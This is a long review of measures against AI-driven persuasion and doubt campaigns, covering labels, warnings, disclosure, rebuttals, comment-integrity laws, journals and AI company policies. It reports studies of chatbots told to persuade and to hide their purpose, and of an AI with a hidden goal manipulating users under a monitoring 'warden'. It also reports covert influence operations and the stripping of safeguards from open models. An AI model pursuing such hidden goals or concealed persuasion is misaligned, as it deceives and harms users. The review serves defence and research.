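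A single reminder that experts agree corrects the misperception that a doubt campaign tries to create, but it does little to raise support for regulation. In Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment, even modest dissent reduced policy support. A campaign may therefore be able to lower support by making experts look divided more easily than a reminder can raise it. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different methods.

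After reading the message, people with low trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, because they had started further from the truth. Earlier studies still found the effect on estimates days or weeks later. But the 27-country test included no opposing message, and the petition experiment showed that an opposing message can completely undo the benefit. Consensus messages are also useless where there is no consensus to report, as with a newly suspected chemical or the most severe AI risks.

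### Replying to a denier

In six experiments, 1,773 people heard or read someone arguing against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. For some participants, an advocate for science then replied with facts about the subject, an explanation of what was wrong with the denier's technique, or both. For the rest, no advocate appeared.

If a denier said that nobody should accept a vaccine until it was 100% safe, an advocate could describe the vaccine's safety record or point out that no medical product, not even aspirin, can meet that demand. The tobacco industry set a similarly impossible standard when it kept calling for more research.

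The denier had the most influence when nobody replied. Replying with facts reduced the denier's influence on attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and on intentions by 0.33, while exposing the denier's technique reduced both by 0.31. Combining the two replies was not clearly better than using one. There was no sign that replying could backfire, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, who were the most susceptible to the denier.

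These experiments used human-written arguments and measured the effect straight after the debate. The denier was always wrong, so the results cannot show what happens when an advocate accuses an honest critic of using such a technique. If a toxicologist reasonably asks for one more study, an advocate could accuse them of demanding the impossible, and an audience might believe it.

Replying also requires knowing what the audience has heard, which is feasible in a televised debate but much harder when a chatbot makes a different argument to each person in private.

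### Labels that only identify the AI

The simplest measure against AI persuasion is a label. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this knowledge makes a chatbot less persuasive (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

In one experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot followed the fact-based instructions that had been most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. For a third group, the card also gave the chatbot's purpose and instructions, and the banner also said that the chatbot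 had instructions to change their opinion.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

Every group had a persuasive conversation, so the differences between the groups are more reliable than the shifts within each group. The results rule out any effect of the plain label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

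Almost all participants who saw the label remembered it (97.8%), but it gave them little new information. At least 98% of each group recognised that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that had not been there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier experiments with similar results. In one, labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In another, an AI was about as persuasive whether or not people believed they were talking to a human.

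A label might matter more in a comment thread, where readers could otherwise mistake an invented citizen for a real one. Even there, it would show only that the text was AI-generated. An honest nurse's AI-drafted comment and a letter from Philip Morris's online tool would carry the same label, although only the letter had a hidden sponsor.

### Disclosing the intent to persuade

The fuller disclosure cut the chatbot's effect roughly in half. The disclosure card named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its instructions, described its method, and revealed that it was instructed not to admit its purpose. The experiment cannot show which of these details mattered most.

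The reduction in the chatbot's influence appeared across all 60 policies, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that it depended on people's initial views. Participants who saw the disclosure thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not become noticeably angrier. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. They stayed in the conversation slightly longer than participants who saw no disclosure, so early exits do not explain the reduction.

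A shift of about six points remained even with the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the shift immediately, and they warn that people may stop noticing disclosures they see often.

The experiment also did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They may have discounted everything the chatbot said. In that case, a health agency that openly used a chatbot to promote a vaccine would also be much less persuasive. That loss might be acceptable for the sake of honesty, but a campaigner who disclosed nothing would avoid it.

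### A general warning about chatbots

People may not need to know a particular chatbot's purpose to resist its persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning before they talked to an AI about politics. It explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

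Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the AI's persuasive effect by an average of 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 on housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 on 15 political questions. In the second, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

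When the results are pooled in points, the warning reduced the average shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, from 8.4 points among people who received no warning. That reduction is closer to a quarter than a half, probably because the two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently. The warning helped by either calculation, but "about half" is a less precise description here than in the British trial.

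Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people would still accept accurate information from an AI, because every participant talked to an AI instructed to argue one side. Orchinik and Rand say that warnings might work differently on factual beliefs, and call for tests with beneficial persuasion.

Experiments on correcting false beliefs offer some clues about warnings. In *Just the Facts*, telling people the AI's aim in advance made no detectable difference, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning of political bias weakened the chatbot's corrections. A warning that gives people a reason to dismiss the speaker can make even an honest speaker less persuasive, while one that encourages them to examine the argument may do little harm if the argument is well supported. An experiment could test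 this by giving each kind of warning before both accurate and misleading conversations about the same risk.

### A second AI that advises the user

A second AI can monitor a conversation and alert the user when it detects manipulation, rather than warning them in advance. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a warden. The warden reads each exchange and can send the user private advice, but it cannot block or change what the other AI writes.

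The study tested the warden with 120 people who made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards a fund with a high broker's fee. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

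The warden was a weaker model than the AI it was watching. In simulations where other LLMs played the users, even the weakest wardens cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. The results for weaker wardens matter because a campaigner may well have a better model than the reader does. But Wachowiak and colleagues also found that simulated users often behaved differently from real ones, so the human trial gives a better estimate of the size of the effect.

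The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, users with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

Whether the warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 5 of every 100 conversations are manipulative. At the trial's rates, the warden would prevent about 2 bad decisions in those 5 conversations and cause about 8 in the other 95. If all mistakes are equally bad, it does more good than harm only when at least roughly one conversation in five is manipulative. The trial was small, so this threshold is approximate, and some of the apparent mistakes were harmless, such as sending an assistant one file instead of opening a whole folder. A warden that intervened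 less often might do better, as might one that people turned on only for high-stakes decisions.

In the trial, the warden could work out from the conversation which decisions were better, but it would need reliable outside evidence to judge a claim about a solvent's effect on the liver. A warden that only objected to one-sided arguments could promote false balance.

### When the sponsor does not cooperate

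Disclosure of intent depends on the campaigner, who has the most to lose from it. Philip Morris named itself only in small print, and the operators of Acutus apparently invented a reporter. A campaigner could also disclose a false purpose, such as public education. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit.

The other measures can work without the sponsor's help, as long as someone else reaches the reader. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of 5 cents per viewer, showing an inoculation video to a million people on YouTube would cost about $50,000. A public agency could afford that, but viewers might see the video weeks before they encountered the campaign, whereas participants in the AI trials read their warnings immediately before the conversation. An AI company or browser maker could show a general warning at the right moment. Users could also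 install a warden on their own, but those who do are probably already more cautious than most.

The table ranks the measures by how well trials support the stated result, not by how well the measures work. "Immediate" means researchers measured the effect only right after the message or conversation.

| Measure | Result | How long it lasted | Tested against | Trust in accurate information | Needs the sponsor's help? |
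|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consensus message | Corrects estimates of scientific agreement, with little effect on other beliefs and none shown on policy support | Days to weeks, for the estimates | Human-written denial in some trials, no opposing message in the largest | No sign of harm | No |
| 2. Inoculation | Helps people spot misleading content, but gave little protection against 20 messages in a row | A week or more, longer with boosters | Human-written material | Probably no harm, though studies of one game disagree | No |
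| 3. Rebuttal | Reduces a denier's influence by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations | Immediate | Human-written arguments | Not tested on honest critics | No |
| 4. Label identifying the AI | Makes no meaningful difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness | Immediate | AI conversation, and AI-written messages in an earlier study | Not tested | Yes, unless a platform adds it |
| 5. General warning about chatbots | Reduces persuasion by a quarter to a half | Immediate | AI conversation | No clear fall in trust in AI, but accurate advice not tested | No |
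| 6. Disclosure of intent | Reduces persuasion by about half | Immediate | AI conversation | Not tested, but may weaken honest persuasion | Yes |
| 7. AI warden | Cuts successful manipulation from 65% to 30% | Immediate | AI conversation | Appropriate decisions fell by 8.6 pp when the AI was honest | No |

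## Which measures help regulators, journals and AI companies?

Regulators can best defend against mass-produced letters by weighing the arguments and ignoring the number of letters, which US law already allows. This does little to reveal a hidden sponsor, and the lawsuits that have exposed sponsors took years. Researchers have run trials of very few measures for institutions, mainly changes to how AI models argue, which a campaigner can avoid by choosing another model. Some of the other measures are supported by a real case, but many rest on argument alone.

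### Weighing arguments instead of counting letters

US federal agencies must consider the "relevant matter presented" in public comments, and courts expect them to answer any comment that raises a significant issue. The law does not require them to count comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends better procedures to other agencies, has avoided the question of whether the number of comments should ever matter. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) covers only how to process them. In a statement attached to it, Randolph May, a senior fellow, endorsed a colleague's warning against treating the comment process as a vote. Many people do see it that way, while regulators mostly want technical information, according to the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*.

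Comment totals on regulations.gov were unreliable until recently. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal to change federal grant rules, but the site has published only about 165,000. The agency that runs the site stopped asking for this number on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals. In October, a maintenance order for a single Airbus model still showed 656,575 comments received and four published.

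Closing this loophole required few resources and burdened genuine commenters very little, although a petition with 5,000 real signatures presumably now adds only one to the total.

Officials have to group letters that make the same point before they can weigh comments by substance. ACUS recommends software that finds identical or nearly identical comments, and suggests that agencies could publish one example of each. The EPA already publishes a representative letter for mass campaigns. It received 121,798 comments on a rule about which waters federal law protects and published 2,095. Marcum and Haddad think this practice probably explains much of the difference.

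Software that compares wording will miss many letters that an LLM has reworded. Officials could use AI to group letters by argument instead, but it might file an unusual and important objection under a common one. ACUS also advises agencies to put specific questions in the notice of a proposed rule. If an agency uses the notice to ask for measurements of a solvent in real workshops, officials can more easily set aside thousands of general complaints, and a worker who has such measurements knows they are wanted.

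When officials look only for new arguments, they favour people who can afford expertise. A resident with asthma may have nothing to add about the chemistry of smog, and how strongly she feels will count for little. Her experience can still be evidence, but only if she is a real person. ACUS notes that a false name does more damage when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge.

Weighing comments by substance also doesn't solve the problem of 200 separate technical objections, each of which needs an answer. It may also influence politicians less than agency staff. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials decide differently when they don't know how many letters supported each argument. An agency could test this by giving two teams the same comments, telling only one team the totals, and comparing their recommendations.

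### Checks on the people who comment

An agency can also try to stop people from submitting comments under false identities. In the table, "case" means that a real consultation offers some evidence about the measure, and "argument" means that only reasoning supports it.

| Measure | What it could stop | Cost to genuine participants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check, such as reCAPTCHA | Simple scripts | Puzzles can exclude some disabled people | Argument |
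| Confirmation from the named sender | Letters in the name of someone who never agreed | People who miss the message lose their say | Case, inconclusive |
| Proof of identity | Most invented and stolen names | Loss of anonymity, and the risk of a data leak | Argument |
| Rate limit | Bursts from one internet address | Offices, libraries and families share addresses | Case, against crude bots |
| Question about funding | Sponsorship that people would admit if asked | A little time, and possible suspicion of honest experts | Case, many probably did not declare |
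| Weighing by substance | The advantage of sheer volume | Less influence for people without expertise | Argument, though agencies already do it |

A puzzle that checks for a human can only confirm that a person is present. It might have stopped the bots that filled in the UK's vaping form, although software can now solve many of these puzzles. The customers who sent Philip Morris's drafts to the European Commission would have passed, because they appear to have been real people.

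Asking people to confirm their messages is a stronger check, but it worked poorly when the air quality agency in Southern California tried it after the emails had arrived. Only two of the 172 people it contacted confirmed that they had sent a message. At that rate, counting only confirmed emails would have reduced 20,000 to about 230 and could have excluded many genuine ones. People would probably respond more often to a link that arrived as soon as they pressed "send". The agency has since considered a secure comment portal, Takemura reports.

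Stronger checks put the greatest burden on the people who gained most from online commenting. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions carers, shift workers and people with disabilities, who often cannot attend a meeting. It also describes lighter options. An agency could ask for a postcode, ask about people's stake in the issue (such as whether they cycle regularly, if the proposal concerns bike lanes), or verify people privately and let them comment anonymously. A campaigner can easily invent a postcode or claim to cycle, so asking for these details would mostly stop careless campaigners.

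Suppose the UK government had accepted no more than 20 responses an hour from each internet address. Sending the 90,835 fake responses from one address would have taken about six months, longer than the consultation was open, but sending them from ten would have taken only 19 days. The limit would have slowed the operation and perhaps made it more expensive, but it could also have blocked responses from a union office or a school where many people wanted to respond on the same afternoon.

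### California's new law and the proposals elsewhere

California has gone furthest in legislation. Its governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, after votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Like most California laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law, which excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment on rules, speak at public meetings or request public records. The law also bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't submit far more than an ordinary person would. The section containing the ban sets no penalty.

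The ban covers false identities only if AI helped create the false impression. This condition is awkward because CiviClick, whose campaign against the gas appliance rules did most to inspire the law, denies having used AI. A prosecutor would have to disprove such a denial before the ban could apply to similar conduct. The law also doesn't cover hidden sponsorship. A tool like Philip Morris's could probably operate under it, since each user is a real person sending one letter.

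Agencies may use certain software to check for AI, but it will hardly help with letters. *SB 1159* (2026), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the tools as covering audio, images and video, with no mention of text. The committee also admitted that the bill's effect was "not entirely clear", because no agency was treating AI systems as people. The committee proposed the ban on false representation and the protection for people's own use of AI, and both became law.

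Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may comment at local meetings under an alias, and that officials could hardly find out who had used AI without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient person by declaring them to be an AI. Supporters overstated some of the evidence. For example, a coalition of local governments wrote that "many" people had denied sending the Southern California emails, but only three had.

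The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require federal agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and could publish a single example, stating how many similar ones they had received. The bill defines mass comments as an organised set of "identical, or substantively identical" submissions. Agencies would have to decide whether 20,000 differently worded letters making the same argument meet that definition. The bill would not change how much weight they give to such letters. According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, a House committee approved the bill in July 2026, with 24 Republicans voting for it and 19 Democrats against. It has not become law.

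In August 2026, calls for a crackdown on fake comments in Ohio still came mainly from campaigners. SEJ quotes one of them, Catherine Turcer of Common Cause Ohio, a group that promotes public participation.

ACUS reopened the subject on 26 October 2026 by asking the public for information on how agencies process comments. The project covers the use of contractors and AI to receive, analyse and answer comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). ACUS's members are due to consider the results in December 2027 or June 2028. Until then, its advice dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Agencies can decline to follow ACUS's recommendations.

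### Getting sponsors to name themselves

The simplest disclosure rule is to ask on the comment form who wrote the comment and who paid for it. The US Supreme Court similarly requires outsiders who file briefs in its cases to state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and to name anyone else who paid for it.

When the US workplace safety agency proposed limits on silica dust in 2013, it too asked people who submitted scientific studies to disclose their funding. David Michaels, who wrote *Doubt Is Their Product*, led the agency at the time. Some senators objected that the request could discourage people from commenting. Voluntary disclosure can also miss many links to industry. In the EU's 2010 tobacco consultation, fewer than 3% of respondents declared a link to the industry, although later analysis traced many more responses to its campaigns. If disclosure were compulsory, hiding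 a link would at least require a false statement, which a regulator could punish if evidence emerged later. But compulsory disclosure might also make readers dismiss a sound study because a company had paid for it.

The EU has stricter rules for advertisements. Since October 2025, political advertising, including advertising designed to influence legislation or regulation, has had to carry a label naming its sponsor. Philip Morris's posters in tobacco shops might qualify. But the label would appear only on the posters, and the letters the Commission received would still name only the citizen.

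Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires AI companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems already on the market got a few extra months to comply with the marking rule. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An operation like Acutus could therefore avoid this disclosure in the EU by employing an editor, and Article 50 would not require it to name its clients.

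Governments have agreed to go beyond disclosure for tobacco. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines to the treaty advise officials to deal with the industry only when strictly necessary, and to do so openly. No comparable treaty covers chemicals, fossil fuels or AI.

This duty conflicts with the principle that anyone may answer a public consultation. *We still allow the tobacco industry to have a say* (Jongenelis, Anderson and Jones, 2025) examines this conflict in 13 Australian consultations on vaping held between 2017 and 2023. It found that 406 of the 6,198 submissions came from the tobacco or vape industries or from people and groups that had received benefits from them. In a random sample of 196 of those submissions, 96% misused evidence, for example by leaving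 out important findings or quoting a source out of context. Almost half cited work with industry funding or links.

Jongenelis and colleagues conclude that governments should reject the views of anyone with a commercial interest. Their figures support scepticism about industry evidence more than a ban. The researchers report no comparable figure for submissions from health charities or ordinary citizens, some of whom presumably misuse evidence too. A ban would also exclude shopkeepers who know how teenagers get vapes, and it would give companies another reason to speak through people whose links to them are hard to find. A government could instead accept industry submissions under the company's own name, publish them separately and leave them out of any count of public support.

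### Lawsuits and the records an AI campaign would leave

Lawsuits made most of the tobacco companies' internal documents public, because courts can order companies to hand over files they would not volunteer. No other measure has produced such detailed evidence about hidden sponsors, but the lawsuits took decades.

The investigation of the net neutrality comments was faster. New York's attorney general published her findings four years after the consultation, and three marketing companies that had supplied comments agreed to pay more than $4 million. But her office did not find that the broadband companies that paid for the campaign knew about the fraud. Sponsors who leave the details to contractors can escape liability even when an investigator obtains the records.

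An AI-run campaign could leave better evidence than one run on paper. Someone has to tell the model what to write, and an instruction such as "write as a worried parent who opposes the limit" would show intent as clearly as a memo from 1953. The campaign might also leave rejected drafts, posting schedules, lists of invented names, and bills from an AI company. Some operators have already revealed such material by accident. DC Weekly published articles that still contained its instructions to the model, and Acutus left its editing records exposed.

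These records can also disappear quickly. AI companies delete many customer conversations after a set period, so a lawyer who sues five years later may find nothing. Courts can prevent this if they act in time, as in 2025, when a federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT records that it would otherwise have deleted. A campaigner who runs an open model on their own computers controls the only copy of the records and can erase it.

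Legislators could require firms that produce public comments for clients to keep, for several years, the client's name, the instructions to the AI and proof of each signatory's consent. An investigator could then check CiviClick's denial against its records. This proposal is based on reasoning rather than evidence that it works, and keeping such records could harm people's privacy. They can be sensitive, as shown by the Dutch complaint about the data that Philip Morris's tool collected on people's nicotine use.

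### What journals can do

Journals could limit how many letters they accept from one author in a year. The physician who produced 84 letters on 58 topics would have exceeded almost any reasonable limit, but each journal may have seen only one or two of them. A limit would therefore work only if journals shared their counts. It would also block some letters from honest, prolific critics, such as a statistician who regularly checks published trials.

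Checking authors' identities also has limits. Many journals ask for an ORCID, a free number that distinguishes researchers with similar names, but anyone can register for one. A university email address is stronger evidence, but requiring one would exclude retired scientists, doctors in small clinics and patients. Neither check would have stopped the recent surge in letters if, as seems likely, most of the signatures were genuine.

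Editors might learn more by checking what a letter cites, since a false citation first made Chaccour suspicious. They could use software to compare each claim with its reference, then ask the criticised authors to reply before publication. Editors would then be judging the criticism by its content, so an unknown author with a sound objection would only be delayed.

Rules on authorship and funding depend on journals to enforce them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells journals not to list chatbots as authors and to require authors to disclose their use of AI. *Science of Climate Change* was free to set its own policy, so it could list Grok 3 as the lead author of a paper. Funding statements alert readers to possible bias but do not show which results a sponsor chose not to publish.

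Access to data and analysis records would make selective reporting easier to find. A journal could require authors who use AI agents to submit a record of every analysis the agents tried, since the 99 unreported models may be more informative than the one in the paper. The closest test of this is an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which an AI auditor could see the full record. Excluding the runs the auditor rejected reduced the bias but did not remove it.

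Campaigners can also use transparency rules against sound research. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to some studies whose data were not available for others to check. Scientists objected that this would hurt research on pollution and health, which often depends on confidential medical records, and a court struck the rule down within weeks. If independent researchers could examine such records in a secure facility, they could check the studies without publishing anyone's medical history.

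### What AI companies can do

Major AI companies forbid customers to use their systems for covert influence operations. They can enforce this rule more easily against false identities than against doubt campaigns, because a request for the weaknesses in a pesticide study looks the same from a lobbyist as from a student. A company can identify the lobbyist more reliably by the scale of the requests. An account that asks for 20,000 letters from different citizens has no obvious honest purpose, and the company could ask the customer who the client is. This would burden researchers who need large sets of invented letters, which several of the persuasion experiments required.

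OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on some of the accounts they shut down. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 social media personas for several clients, and to decide when each should comment on or share a post. Such reports describe methods that outsiders could hardly work out from the posts alone. They are weaker evidence of how common the practice is, because each company chooses which cases to publish and may have an interest in the subject, as OpenAI did when it exposed the campaign against data centres.

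Nobody has shown that closing a campaign's AI accounts reduces its output for long. Researchers could test this if AI companies gave social media platforms the details of each network on the day they banned it. The platforms could then check whether the network's social media accounts stopped posting, posted less or carried on with another model.

Experiments give better evidence about changing how the models behave. Telling AI to be accurate and having it refuse requests both made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Limiting the speed and length of its responses removed its advantage over coached debaters. Those limits would hardly matter for a letter to a regulator, however, and would make AI less useful to someone who wants a long, quick answer.

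All these measures are less effective when campaigners use models with freely available weights. Developers can set conditions of use for these models, but they cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, cut off a user or recall the copies. A user can also remove the safeguards and, as Hackenburg's team showed, make even a small open model much more persuasive. Open models also let universities study persuasion without a company's permission and let small charities draft their comments in private. Restricting open models would hurt those users too, and campaigners could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.
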